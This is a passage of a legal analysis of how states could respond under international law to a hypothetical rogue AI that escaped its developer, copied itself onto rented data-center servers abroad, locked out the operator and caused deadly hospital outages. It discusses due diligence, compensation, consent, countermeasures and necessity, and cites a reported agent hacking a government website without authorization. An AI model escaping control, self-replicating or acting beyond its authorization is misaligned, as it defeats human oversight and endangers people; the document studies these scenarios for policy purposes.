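V's assessment must also count the operator's staff. UNIDIR raises the possibility that civilian technicians could lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities, but routine maintenance of a building where an AI happens to rent machines should not have that effect. V could protect the staff by warning them to leave, and a few hours' notice would also let hospitals move their data. But the AI could use the same hours to copy itself elsewhere. V may therefore be able to give only a short warning, enough for staff to leave but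 not for hospitals to move their data, and would then have to include the hospitals' losses in its assessment.

### What states can do in peacetime

Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argue in *Data Centers at War* that the decisions governments and companies make in peacetime about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risks to civilians once a conflict begins.

The defending side has legal duties of its own. Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires it, to the maximum extent feasible, to keep civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives. McKenzie and Massingham argue that designers of digital infrastructure must take this obligation into account. In their March article, Klonowska and Schmitt suggested three ways for armed forces to do so:

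- They can stay out of data centers that serve civilians, as South Korea has done by building a separate one for defense.
- They can use commercial providers but keep military data in physically separate units.
- If they must share, they can avoid data centers that support critical services such as health care and banking.

Moffet and Travers argue that physical separation should be a duty, comparing a shared data center to a munitions factory in a residential district. UNIDIR leaves open whether feasible precautions include physical separation.

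Separation works for an army because a government knows where it has put its own data. H did not put the AI on the campus and may not have known it was there. For this threat, H would gain more from making sure its hospitals can run without any one data center. The backups should be in another region, and preferably in another country. Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, while Russian rules and Western sanctions have concentrated Russia's at home. The Digital Economic Security Lab considers this concentration a reason Russia is now more exposed.

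H's failure to take such steps would not release V from its own duties. V would have to plan around the hospitals that actually depend on the campus, even if a more careful government would have moved them off it.

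## Deciding whether the host state broke its duty of due diligence

V may have a legal claim against H for leaving the AI running, whether or not V has the right to bomb the campus. The claim would be that H breached its duty of due diligence, which H can do without controlling the AI or wanting the attack. V would have to show that H knew or should have known about the attack and did too little to stop it.

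### The mines in the Corfu Channel

The leading case arose in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. In May 1946 an Albanian battery fired at two British cruisers there. Britain insisted that its warships had a right to pass, and on October 22 it sent two cruisers and two destroyers through, partly to see how Albania would react. One destroyer, the *Saumarez*, struck a mine in Albanian waters, and the other, the *Volage*, struck a second mine after taking her in tow. The Court's summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), gives 45 dead and 42 wounded, though other accounts give 44 dead.

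The two countries took the dispute to the International Court of Justice. Britain suggested that Albania had laid the mines, but offered no evidence. It then argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. The court's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) found that claim unproven too, and concluded that the minelayers were unknown.

Britain won on a third argument, that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever had laid them. Albania had been watching the strait closely and demanding that foreign ships ask permission to enter. After the minefield was discovered, Albania protested against the British navy's activities but neither protested against the minelaying nor investigated it. The nearest mine was only 500 meters from the shore, and the minelayers would have needed at least two hours. The Court's experts sent a blacked-out boat past an Albanian look-out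 post on a moonless night, and observers at the post clearly saw and heard it.

That knowledge gave Albania a duty to warn shipping. The Court based the duty on several general principles, including that a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights. Albanian look-outs had reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, which left enough time to warn them. Albania did nothing, and the Court held it responsible for the explosions and the deaths.

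In a separate judgment on compensation, *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the Court awarded Britain £843,947. Most of this, £700,087, was for the loss of the *Saumarez*. Repairs and lost stores on the *Volage* came to £93,812, and pensions and other costs for the dead and injured to £50,048. The Court's experts valued the loss of the *Saumarez* slightly higher than Britain did, but the Court could not award more than Britain had asked for. Albania did not attend the hearing and did not settle the debt until the 1990s, when it agreed to pay $2 million.

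The International Court of Justice ruled against Britain on one point, its minesweeping operation. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy had swept the strait over Albania's objections and cut loose 22 mines, with an aircraft carrier and cruisers standing by. Britain said it had to secure the mines as evidence before somebody removed them, and defended the sweep as a lawful intervention and as self-help. The Court rejected both defenses. It regarded the supposed right of intervention as a "policy of force" that only the most powerful states could use. Albania's failures were extenuating circumstances, but the Court still declared that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, though it awarded no money.

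Under the judgment, V could hold H responsible without proving who or what was behind the attack, just as Britain did not have to identify the minelayers. But H's breach would not entitle V to send soldiers to the campus to seize servers as evidence. Britain did not argue that the minesweeping was self-defense against an armed attack, so the judgment does not settle whether V could use force under Article 51.

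### Smoke, genocide and climate

In a slightly earlier case, which involved no attack, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged land across the border in Washington State. According to InforMEA, an online portal on environmental treaties and case law, the arbitrators in 1938 ordered the payment of $78,000 for damage since 1932. In 1941 they added that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. The injury had to be established by "clear and convincing evidence".

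The smelter's owners in *Trail Smelter* were not trying to hurt anyone, so V could still rely on this line of cases if a court saw the AI as an escaped hazard rather than an attacker.

*Bosnian Genocide* (2007) dealt with a state's failure to restrain people it could influence. Law Times' *Responsibility of states for genocide crimes* explains that the duty to prevent genocide concerns a state's conduct, not the outcome. Serbia was responsible because it had manifestly failed to take the measures reasonably available to it. The Court added that a state could not excuse itself by proving that its own efforts would have failed, since several states acting together might have succeeded. H could expect the same reply if it argued that disconnecting its copies was pointless while C and D left theirs running. However, the Court was interpreting the Genocide Convention and said it was not setting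 a rule for every duty to prevent harm.

The International Law Commission took a more regulatory approach in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm, which are separate from its articles on state responsibility. The articles on prevention cover lawful activities that risk causing significant harm in another country through their physical consequences. A state should require prior authorization for such activities, have the risks assessed, and notify the countries that might be harmed. In an emergency, it should notify them without delay. The Commission had in mind installations such as dams and chemical plants. It is unclear whether the deaths in V meet the requirement of physical consequences, because they resulted from signals sent over a network.

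The most recent authority is the Court's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which confirmed that customary law requires states to use all means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate. A state can breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions. The standard depends on factors such as the available science, international standards, the gravity of the risk and the state's capabilities. A Columbia Law School commentary on the opinion stressed that the Court wanted these matters "determined objectively", so H could not satisfy a court just by saying it had done what it thought best.

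An advisory opinion is not binding, and this one concerns the environment. Its reasoning about private companies still helps V, because the operator in H and the developer in B are both private.

### The elements of the duty

These cases do not all apply the same rule. Coco and Dias (2024), in *‘Handle with Care’*, a chapter on due diligence and AI, distinguish two customary duties, which they call the *Corfu Channel* principle and the no-harm principle:

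| | *Corfu Channel* principle | No-harm principle |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | The state knows, or should know, of the harmful act | There is a risk of significant harm, which scientific developments may reveal |
| What kind of harm it covers | Acts contrary to another state's rights | Significant harm to people, property or the environment, even from lawful activities |
| How serious the harm must be | The principle has no fixed threshold | More than detectable, but not necessarily serious |
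| What the state must do | What is reasonable given its capacity | What is feasible in the circumstances |

Under either principle, a state does not have to do the impossible. A poor country can satisfy the duty with measures that would be inadequate in a rich one. But Coco and Dias add that every state must set up the minimum laws and institutions it needs to act. H could not excuse itself by saying that it had no official responsible for data centers and no law allowing anyone to close one. A state cannot rely on its own law to justify breaching an international obligation.

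The more serious the risk, the more care the state must take. A small chance of disaster can call for as much care as a large chance of lesser harm. In self-defense, by contrast, the scale of a possible catastrophe does not make an attack imminent. So V can reasonably ask H to do a great deal about a dangerous AI long before V could claim any right to use force.

The *Corfu Channel* principle covers acts "contrary to the rights" of other states, which makes it hard to apply to a rogue AI that has no legal obligations to violate. Armed groups and criminal hackers pose a similar problem, because most rules of international law bind only states. Under *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, the test is whether the operation would have violated the victim's rights if the host state had carried it out. H would plainly have violated V's rights if it had shut down V's hospitals and killed 30 people, so the deadly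 outage meets this test whatever the AI's legal status.

### Whether the duty covers digital infrastructure

The Tallinn experts treated due diligence as binding law for computer networks. Rule 6 of their manual requires a state to exercise due diligence to keep its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its control, from being used for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Under Rule 7, it must take all feasible measures to end such operations.

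Governments have been more cautious. In 2015 a group of experts appointed by governments under a UN mandate agreed that states "should not knowingly allow" the use of their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology, but presented this as a voluntary norm. A successor group explained in 2021 that a state should take reasonable steps within its capacity to end such activity, and may ask other states or private companies for help if it cannot. The group added that a notified state should acknowledge the notice, and that doing so does not mean accepting the accusation.

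Many governments nevertheless consider the duty binding:

| Position | Governments |
|---|---|
| Due diligence binds states in cyberspace | Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, and the members of the African Union and the European Union in joint statements |
| A binding rule has not been established, or is doubtful | Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, the United States |

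The *Due diligence* entry in CCDCOE's online guide to cyber law lists most of the individual states that support the duty. Ireland is especially clear, calling due diligence a primary rule of international law whose breach makes a state responsible. Völkerrechtsblog's *Divergent Digital Futures* compares the European and African statements and finds that they agree on the basic elements. Both accept that a state may be presumed to know something, depending on its capacity and circumstances, and that it must take all appropriate measures that are reasonably available and feasible.

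The doubters object on different grounds. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and *opinio juris* needed for a general obligation. The United Kingdom objected to a specific rule for cyberspace, reasoning that states would hardly have adopted a voluntary norm if they had thought they were already bound.

Supporters, including Coco and Dias, reply that *Corfu Channel* stated a general rule, and that a general rule covers a new technology unless states exclude it. They might add that nobody demands separate proof that the ban on force applies to cyber operations, so it would be odd to demand it for due diligence. The disagreement extends beyond computers. Kenny's *The Normative Status of Sovereignty and Due Diligence Obligations in International Law* describes a February 2024 meeting of 24 international lawyers on the status of such obligations, which debates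 over new technologies had made a prominent question.

Supporters of a binding rule have the better argument about the deadly outage. V has told H where the AI is running and that people are dying, and the operator can stop it in 6 hours. V's request is close to what the Court expected of Albania. It is much narrower than an open-ended duty to police all traffic on a state's networks, which governments that resist a cyber rule have good reason to fear. The case for a binding rule is weaker for the data theft, because *Tallinn Manual 2.0* would require serious adverse consequences and spying between states is not generally unlawful in itself.

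V's position may be awkward, because the United States and Israel, two of the clearest supporters of the unwilling-or-unable doctrine, also doubt that this duty is legally binding. If either were V, it would be claiming a right to bomb H for failing to stop the AI while doubting that H was legally obliged to stop it.

### What lawyers have written about AI

No court has applied due diligence to an AI that escaped its developer, but several authors have considered related cases. Coco and Dias rely mainly on AI's known failures outside the conditions it was trained for. In their example, a state lets companies on its territory use facial recognition on ethnic groups abroad that the software was not trained to recognize. The state should have known that this could cause harm. They recommend precautions including impact assessments, testing, continued human oversight and regulation.

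The paper goes too far in one passage, which says that states are liable for any use of AI on their territory that causes significant harm abroad. That would make H responsible even if it had disconnected the AI as soon as it learned of it. The claim also fits badly with the paper's own account, in which a state has to do only what is feasible.

Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by staff of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, is more tentative. It says international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory, including care to protect companies and individuals abroad. But responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, and an agent may do something nobody predicted, which the article describes as a gap in accountability.

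The gap is much narrower for H than for B. Once V has notified H, H does not have to predict anything, because the attack is already happening. Foreseeability matters mainly when V complains about what a state failed to do before the escape.

V could use an argument from Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) for that earlier period. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, they contend that states must already regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse postponing action against a grave and irreversible danger. They argue that the human right to life then turns this principle into a positive obligation to regulate.

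Both steps are open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact legal content of the precautionary principle is still debated, although the Court's climate opinion treats precaution as part of due diligence. Human rights treaties generally protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, and the patients in V were outside the jurisdiction of both H and B. An outage that kills 30 people is also far from extinction. The argument supports the view that a government ought to supervise its AI developers more strongly than the view that H owes V compensation.

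Industry warnings may do more to establish foreseeability. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI are needed in response to company leaders' statements about its dangers. Those statements could also be evidence in a lawsuit. After Anthropic's public warnings in October 2026 about models that copy themselves, a government could hardly claim that nobody had thought of the danger. But H could not have learned from a general warning about AI that this particular AI was on this campus.

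The incidents of 2026 also help establish foreseeability. In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*, a 2026 post on the blog EJIL: Talk!, Tsvetelina van Benthem mentions a September report that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorization. She asks what would follow if a state's defensive AI interfered with another state's sovereignty without the knowledge of the people who deployed it, and in particular whether violating sovereignty requires intent.

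If it does, H could argue that the *Corfu Channel* principle did not apply because an AI acting for nobody violated none of V's rights. This would be a poor reason to excuse H after a warning. Due diligence concerns what H knew and what it failed to do, and V can prove both without knowing what the AI intended. V could also rely on the no-harm principle, which does not require a violation of V's rights.

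### Whether H must monitor rented servers

If the AI had been running on the campus for three weeks before V's notice, V might argue that H should have found it. But most of the Tallinn experts rejected a duty to monitor networks. CCDCOE likewise describes due diligence as an obligation of conduct that does not include a duty of prevention. The UN experts wrote in 2021 that states are not expected to monitor all digital activity on their territory.

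A government that inspected every rented accelerator would see the medical records, trade secrets and private messages of thousands of customers, and could easily use that power for other purposes. It might still miss the AI, whose work could look like any other customer's.

The no-harm principle, by contrast, can require a state to act on a risk before anyone complains. Coco and Dias also cite the International Law Commission's view that a state must keep up with technological change. The two positions are compatible if H's duty before a warning is to regulate data centers rather than to search them. H could require operators to check the identity of customers who rent large numbers of accelerators, to report signs of an AI running without an owner, and to be able to disconnect any customer quickly. It could also appoint an official to receive foreign warnings at night. Customary law probably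 does not yet require all of this, but a state that had done none of it would find it harder to argue later that it lacked the means to act.

Some governments already have part of this system. According to EJIL: Talk!, the United Kingdom designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and such designations impose duties of risk mitigation and notification on operators. If H had a similar system and the operator reported a suspicious customer two days before V's notice, H's knowledge would date from that report. If the operator had not told H, the operator's knowledge would not count as H's.

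*Corfu Channel* may give states an incentive to watch their territory less closely, because the Court inferred Albania's knowledge partly from how closely Albania watched its waters. Constructive knowledge limits this advantage. If three other countries had complained about attacks from the same campus in the previous month, a court could find that H should have known about the AI even if no minister had read the complaints.

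### H's three responses

The table assumes that the duty covers digital infrastructure and that V's notice contained enough evidence to act on:

| H's response | Data theft | Deadly outage | No attack yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnects the AI at hour 10 | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Lacks the means and asks for help at hour 24 | Probably no breach | Possible breach, because of the delay | Probably no breach |
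| Refuses to act at hour 24 | Disputed | Breach | Probably no breach until harm occurs |

If H disconnects the AI at hour 10, it has met its legal duty. About three people die in those 10 hours at the even death rate assumed earlier, but H does not have to guarantee V's safety. V could complain only about what H failed to do before the notice.

A host that lacks the means to stop the AI does not breach its duty by failing to stop it, but it may do so by waiting 24 hours to ask for help. If the operator told H at hour 3 that the AI had locked the operator out, H could have asked V for engineers at once. The Court thought two hours was long enough for Albania to warn ships, even with 1940s communications. Waiting another 21 hours to make a telephone call while people are dying is difficult to defend. H would have a better excuse if its own engineers had been making progress until hour 20, or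 if V had ignored an earlier request.

H's refusal during the deadly outage is the clearest breach, because H knows about the attack, the harm is grave, and the operator could end H's part in it. What H could reasonably be expected to do would change if V's evidence were weak or if the AI could be stopped only by shutting down the whole campus, but it does not depend on the rent that the AI pays.

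If the AI has not attacked anyone, H's refusal is imprudent but may not yet be unlawful. Coco and Dias write that a state breaches the *Corfu Channel* principle only when an act contrary to another state's rights takes place, and the Court took the same approach to the duty to prevent genocide. But H's duty would exist from hour 0, so if the AI attacked V a week later, V could point to everything H had failed to do in the meantime. Duties to notify and consult may also arise earlier, because they would be of little use if they applied only after the harm.

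C and D are responsible only for their own conduct, so H's refusal would not make C liable if C had disconnected its copies.

### The builder state

B's position is different because the AI has left its territory. By the time V's hospitals fail, officials in B may have no more power over the copies in H than officials in V do. V's complaint against B would therefore be about what B did before the escape or immediately after it.

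The closest precedent is the arbitration over the *Alabama*, a ship that a private shipyard near Liverpool built in 1862 for the Confederacy, the rebel side in the American Civil War. American diplomats warned the British government, but the ship left before an order to detain it arrived. It took on guns and crew in the Azores, then captured or sank more than 60 vessels. In 1872 an arbitral tribunal held that Britain had not used due diligence and rejected gaps in British law as an excuse. It awarded the United States $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and two other ships.

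B resembles Britain in that a private company on its territory built something that left and did harm abroad. The analogy is limited, though, because Britain and the United States had agreed by treaty on the rules that the tribunal applied. Britain had also been warned about a specific ship, while B may have had only general warnings about AI. Finally, the *Alabama* did what its owners wanted, whereas the developer did not want its model to escape.

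V's claim against B would depend on what B's government knew and did:

- **B supervised its developers properly.** It required testing and secure containment, and the AI escaped through a flaw that nobody had found. B has probably not breached any duty, because due diligence does not guarantee success.
- **B had no rules at all.** V could argue under the no-harm principle that B ignored a known risk. This is plausible after the incidents of 2026, but V would have to persuade a court to extend environmental law to software, and to decide what a careful government would have required at the time.
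- **B learned of the escape and kept quiet.** This is V's best case. Albania's fault was its failure to warn approaching ships of a danger it knew about, and B would have failed to warn other countries of an AI it knew was loose.

The third case requires that the government knew, not just the developer. A company might hide an escape for days to protect its reputation. B could be at fault for having no law that required the company to report it, but V would then have to rely on the harder argument about regulation.

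After the escape, B should also help, for example by ordering the developer to hand over its logs, explain how to recognize the model and revoke any access the AI still had to the company's systems. *Bosnian Genocide* supports looking at a state's capacity to influence events beyond its borders, although the Court tied this to the Genocide Convention. If B had a tool that could stop the copies in H and refused to share it because it was a trade secret, V would have good reason to call that a failure of due diligence.

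### What a breach would cost

A state in breach must stop any continuing wrongful conduct, which for H means getting the AI disconnected. It must also make full reparation for the injury the breach caused. Since the dead can't be brought back, V would mostly seek compensation, perhaps with an apology and a promise of better controls.

V would have to prove causation, which can defeat an otherwise strong claim. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the Court required a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between Serbia's failure and the injury. It held Serbia responsible for failing to try to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, but could not say with enough certainty that Serbia would have prevented it by doing its duty, so Bosnia received a declaration and no compensation.

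Suppose H refuses to act, and a diligent host would have disconnected the AI at hour 10. Of the 30 people who die in four days, about 27 die after that point. If deaths fall in proportion to the AI's computing power, as assumed earlier, disconnecting the two-thirds of its accelerators in H would have saved about 18 of them. If the copies in C and D could have kept the hospitals offline by themselves, disconnecting those in H would have saved nobody, and H would argue that it owed V nothing for the deaths.

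H could not reduce the compensation it owed merely because the AI had also caused the harm. The Court ordered Albania to pay the full amount Britain claimed, although it never found that Albania had laid the mines, and the International Law Commission cites the case as an example of how tribunals treat concurrent causes. V would still need to show that action by H would have made a difference. H could ask for a reduction if V's own negligence had contributed to the harm, for instance because a hospital had not maintained its backup generator.

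The best recent guide to amounts is the Court's 2022 award in *Armed Activities*, the case about Uganda's invasion of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Congo had claimed more than $11 billion. The Court awarded $325 million, payable in five annual installments of $65 million:

| Type of damage | Award |
|---|---|
| Harm to people, including deaths, injuries, sexual violence, the recruitment of child soldiers and displacement | $225 million |
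| Damage to property | $40 million |
| Damage to natural resources | $60 million |

The Court attributed an estimated 10,000 to 15,000 deaths to Uganda's breaches. Even if all $225 million had been for those deaths, it would have come to between $15,000 and $22,500 each. At that rate, H would owe at most $675,000 for 30 deaths. The Court was estimating global sums from poor evidence after a long war, so this figure is better read as a minimum than as a standard rate. The United States paid up to $300,000 per victim in its settlement over the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down, which would give $9 million for 30 deaths.

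*Armed Activities* also shows how much depends on who must prove causation. Uganda had occupied the Congolese district of Ituri and failed to restrain armed groups there. For harm there, the Court required Uganda to show that its failure had not caused the particular injury. V would want H to bear the same burden, because H controls the campus and its records. But the Court relied on Uganda's special duties as an occupying power, and H governs its own territory. V could more safely rely on the inferences that *Corfu Channel* allows.

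If V had bombed the campus unlawfully, H's claim against V could be much larger than V's claim against H. Replacing the 38,000 accelerators that were not running the AI would cost $1.14 billion at an assumed price of $30,000 each, more than three times the whole *Armed Activities* award. That figure excludes the buildings, any staff deaths and the other customers' losses.

V might have nowhere to bring its claim in any case. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, in a treaty, by a general declaration or by an agreement about the particular case. Britain and Albania made such an agreement after the Security Council recommended that they go to the Court. A host that had refused to disconnect the AI would have little reason to sign one, unless it wanted the Court to hear a claim of its own.

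## Looking for legal grounds other than self-defense

Compensation would come years too late for the patients in V's hospitals, and V's claim of self-defense could fail for several reasons. V may not need that claim if another rule lets it stop the AI. The other possible grounds are H's consent, a Security Council decision, countermeasures and the plea of necessity. Several writers on AI have also proposed force against dangerous AI projects, in some cases under a treaty.

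V needs no special legal ground for retorsion, which is an unfriendly but lawful act. Stroppa's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* explains that a state may respond in this way to any hostile act, without showing that another state was responsible. V could expel H's diplomats, end voluntary aid or block network traffic from H at its own border. Blocking might stop some of the attacks, but the AI could route its traffic through another country.

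### Consent

If H consents to V's action, V doesn't have to show an armed attack or a breach by H. Under Article 20 of the United Nations articles on state responsibility, an act is not wrongful toward a state that validly consented to it, if the act stays within the limits of that consent. The host that asks for help at hour 24 could invite V's engineers onto the campus or let V disable the 2,000 accelerators remotely. It could even ask V to bomb the building, although its consent would not remove the staff's right to life.

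Consent must come from someone with authority to bind H, normally the head of government, the foreign minister or an official they have authorized. The operator can let V's engineers log in to its computers, but neither the operator nor a provincial governor can waive H's sovereignty. V may not presume that H would have agreed. Consent that V obtained by threatening to bomb the campus would not be valid.

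V must also keep to the terms of H's consent. In *Armed Activities*, Uganda argued that Congo had consented to the presence of Ugandan troops. The International Court of Justice found that this consent covered action against rebels near the border, and that Congo could withdraw it without formality. So if H let V disable 2,000 accelerators, V could not take the whole campus offline, even if that were quicker. If H withdrew its consent at hour 30, V would have to stop or find another legal ground.

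H can waive only its own rights. Estonia keeps backups of government data in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, and the two countries agreed in 2017 to treat the facility as inviolable. If the campus in H contained a similar facility, V would also need the consent of the state that owned the data.

States can consent before an emergency, as they do in the ship-boarding agreements that Deeks used as a model. Advance consent to military force is less reliable. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In December 2015, the Union's Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi and said it would recommend using this power if Burundi did not accept the force. Burundi refused, and the next month the Union's leaders decided not to send troops without Burundi's consent.

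Lawyers disagree about whether a state can irrevocably consent to foreign force on its territory. An agreement limited to remote disconnection would avoid most of that dispute and probably be easier to negotiate.

### Security Council authorization

The Security Council can act on a threat to the peace, a term the UN Charter does not define, whereas self-defense requires an armed attack. In Resolution 1540 (2004), the Council treated the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a threat and required every state to keep them from non-state actors. In Resolution 2177 (2014), it called the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace and security. The Ebola resolution did not authorize force, but it shows that the Council can respond to a danger that no person deliberately caused.

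The Council could therefore act against the AI without deciding whether software can commit an armed attack or whether H has broken its duty of due diligence. It could act even if the AI had not yet harmed anyone. It has a range of measures to choose from:

- It could order H, C and D to disconnect the AI, which Article 25 of the Charter would oblige them to do.
- It could require all states to make their banks and network companies stop serving the AI.
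- It could authorize V, or a group of states, to enter the campus or destroy it.

V would have to stay within the wording of any authorization. In 2011, the Council authorized force to protect civilians in Libya, and Russia and China later complained that NATO had used the authorization to help overthrow the government. Those two states would be more likely to accept a resolution that named the campus, limited the permitted damage and expired after a few days.

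The Security Council can act quickly when its members agree. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened, August 2, 1990, but did not authorize force until November 29. V has only days to act, so an order to disconnect is a more realistic request than permission to bomb.

If a veto blocked all of this, the General Assembly could meet under its 1950 resolution *Uniting for Peace*, as it did in 2022 after Russia vetoed a resolution on Ukraine. The Assembly can only make recommendations, and the 1950 resolution provides for recommending armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Many lawyers also doubt that a recommendation can lift the ban on force. A recommendation could still put political pressure on H and make other governments more willing to cut off the AI.

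### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful but non-forcible act that presses a state to stop its own breach. Stroppa sets out the conditions, which in this case would be:

- H has already breached an obligation it owes to V.
- V directs the measure at H, in order to end the breach or obtain reparation.
- The measure is temporary, reversible as far as possible and commensurate with the injury.
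- V has first called on H to comply. It must also give notice and offer to negotiate, unless the matter is urgent.

H's refusal during the deadly outage could meet the first condition, if due diligence is binding law for digital infrastructure. V could then disable the AI's 2,000 accelerators remotely, even if this would normally violate H's sovereignty. V would have to stop interfering once H had isolated the AI. Locking the accelerators would be easier to defend than burning them out, because a lock is reversible and less likely to count as force.

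H might object that a countermeasure is supposed to change a government's behavior, whereas V is carrying out H's duty itself. V could answer that the purpose of a countermeasure includes ending a continuing breach, and that H can have the machines back as soon as it takes over that duty. The objection would be stronger if V deleted the AI, leaving H with nothing to do.

V acts at its own risk, so its operation would be unlawful if H had in fact done everything due diligence required, even if V sincerely believed otherwise. Stroppa doubts that an autonomous cyber system can judge whether there has been a breach, which state is responsible or what response is proportionate, and would allow such a system to carry out only retorsion. AI systems have improved since that analysis, but V would still be responsible for their mistakes. An official should make the decision, and at hour 24 there is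 time for that.

H's breach does not justify action against other states. During the First World War, Germany sank the *Cysne*, a ship from neutral Portugal, and defended this as a reprisal for its enemies' conduct. An arbitral tribunal held that a state may take reprisals only against the state that provoked them, though it accepted that reprisals might indirectly hurt an innocent state's nationals. V therefore could not use H's refusal to justify disabling the copies in C and D. But some losses to foreign customers in H would not necessarily make the operation there unlawful.

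If V lacked the technical skill, it might ask an ally to carry out the operation, but governments disagree about whether a state that is not itself injured may take countermeasures. The International Law Commission left the question open in 2001. In 2019, Estonia supported such countermeasures and France rejected them.

V could not justify a missile strike as a countermeasure. Under Article 50 of the United Nations articles, a state taking countermeasures must still refrain from the threat or use of force, and the Court had already rejected forcible self-help in *Corfu Channel*. A minority of the Tallinn experts would allow some forcible countermeasures against a use of force that falls short of an armed attack. That view would not help V, because H's breach is a failure to act, not a use of force.

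### The plea of necessity

If H has broken no obligation and will not consent, V's best remaining argument for a remote shutdown is the plea of necessity, the excuse that depends on the danger and not on who caused it. Article 25 of the 2001 articles sets these conditions:

1. The act is the only way for the state to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril.
2. It does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole.
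3. The obligation does not exclude the plea, and the state has not contributed to the emergency.

Courts apply these conditions strictly. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), Hungary argued that ecological dangers justified abandoning a dam project on the Danube. The International Court of Justice accepted that customary law recognizes necessity, but it rejected Hungary's plea because the dangers were too uncertain, Hungary had other ways to deal with them, and it had helped cause the situation. The Court added that the state concerned is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions.

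Several governments accept that the plea of necessity can apply to cyber emergencies. Lahmann (2023), in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, imagines malware that is about to burst a Norwegian gas pipeline. Investigators trace it to a server near Moscow but cannot tell who owns the server, and Norway could disable it only by sending malware of its own. Norway's official position is that a state may in some circumstances disrupt a harmful operation on servers in a third country, even if this violates that country's sovereignty. Lahmann explains that Norway would not have to show that Russia was behind the attack or had failed in its due diligence.

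Norway's published example concerns an "internationally wrongful" cyber operation, which an AI acting for nobody may be unable to commit. Article 25 does not require a wrongful act and can apply to a natural disaster. According to CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, a state that acts against a danger from non-state actors does not have to attribute their conduct to a state. V could therefore invoke necessity without settling whether the AI is an attacker or an escaped hazard.

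V's hospitals and power grid are very likely essential interests. Lahmann quotes Germany's position that protecting certain critical infrastructure may qualify. People are dying, so the danger is also grave and imminent. V would have more trouble meeting the other conditions.

The shutdown must be the only way, so V cannot rely on necessity if other lawful means would work, even if they are more expensive or less convenient. V would have to rule out the same peaceful measures as before a strike in self-defense, and show that disabling only the copies in H would help.

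V must not have contributed substantially to the emergency. Lahmann argues that states should consider how emerging norms on basic cybersecurity affect this condition. One missed software update should not defeat V's plea, but years of ignored warnings about the hospitals' systems might. A builder state that wanted to disable its own escaped military AI abroad would find this condition even harder to meet.

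The operation must also spare H's essential interests. Disabling 2,000 accelerators that run only the AI would normally meet this condition, but taking the whole campus offline might not if H's ambulance service depended on it. V may owe compensation for material losses even if its plea succeeds.

If V needed help from an ally that was not itself in danger, the ally might not be able to rely on V's plea of necessity. Lahmann connects this problem to an older dispute over whether necessity makes an act lawful or merely excuses it. An ally can more easily argue that its help is lawful if V's own act is lawful, whereas an excuse may belong to V alone.

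Three grounds could therefore support a remote shutdown during the deadly outage, depending on how H has responded:

| H's response | Consent | Countermeasure | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply by hour 6 | No | Probably not, because H may not be in breach yet | Possibly, if V cannot reach the operator either |
| Asks for help at hour 24 | Yes, within H's terms | Probably not, because any breach through delay has ended | V does not need it |
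| Refuses at hour 24 | No | Yes, if due diligence is binding | Yes, if no other lawful means would work |

If the AI has not yet attacked V, necessity is a much weaker justification. The Court said in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* that even a distant danger can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but a copy of an AI running quietly on rented machines does not prove that an attack is certain and inevitable.

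### Whether necessity can excuse force

Lawyers disagree about whether necessity can ever excuse force. Stroppa reports that the International Law Commission took no position and that the Tallinn experts could not agree. Some thought only self-defense could justify force. Others argued that this limit would leave a state unable to respond to a harmful cyber operation that amounted to force but not to an armed attack. France's position, as reproduced by CCDCOE, is that measures taken out of necessity "remain peaceful".

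V could cite Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon* in 1967, although the ship, unlike the campus in H, was not on another state's territory. The Liberian oil tanker had run aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and its oil threatened the English coast. After other methods failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Britain offered no legal justification, but no state protested. Like the rogue AI, the oil was a danger that nobody controlled on foreign-owned private property.

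In 1980 the Commission considered, but did not decide, whether necessity might cover limited incursions, including one to neutralize a source of trouble that threatened to spread across a border. V could cite that discussion to defend a short raid to unplug the AI's machines. Belgium went further in 1999 and argued before the Court that necessity could justify NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The Court later found that it had no jurisdiction, so it never ruled on the argument.

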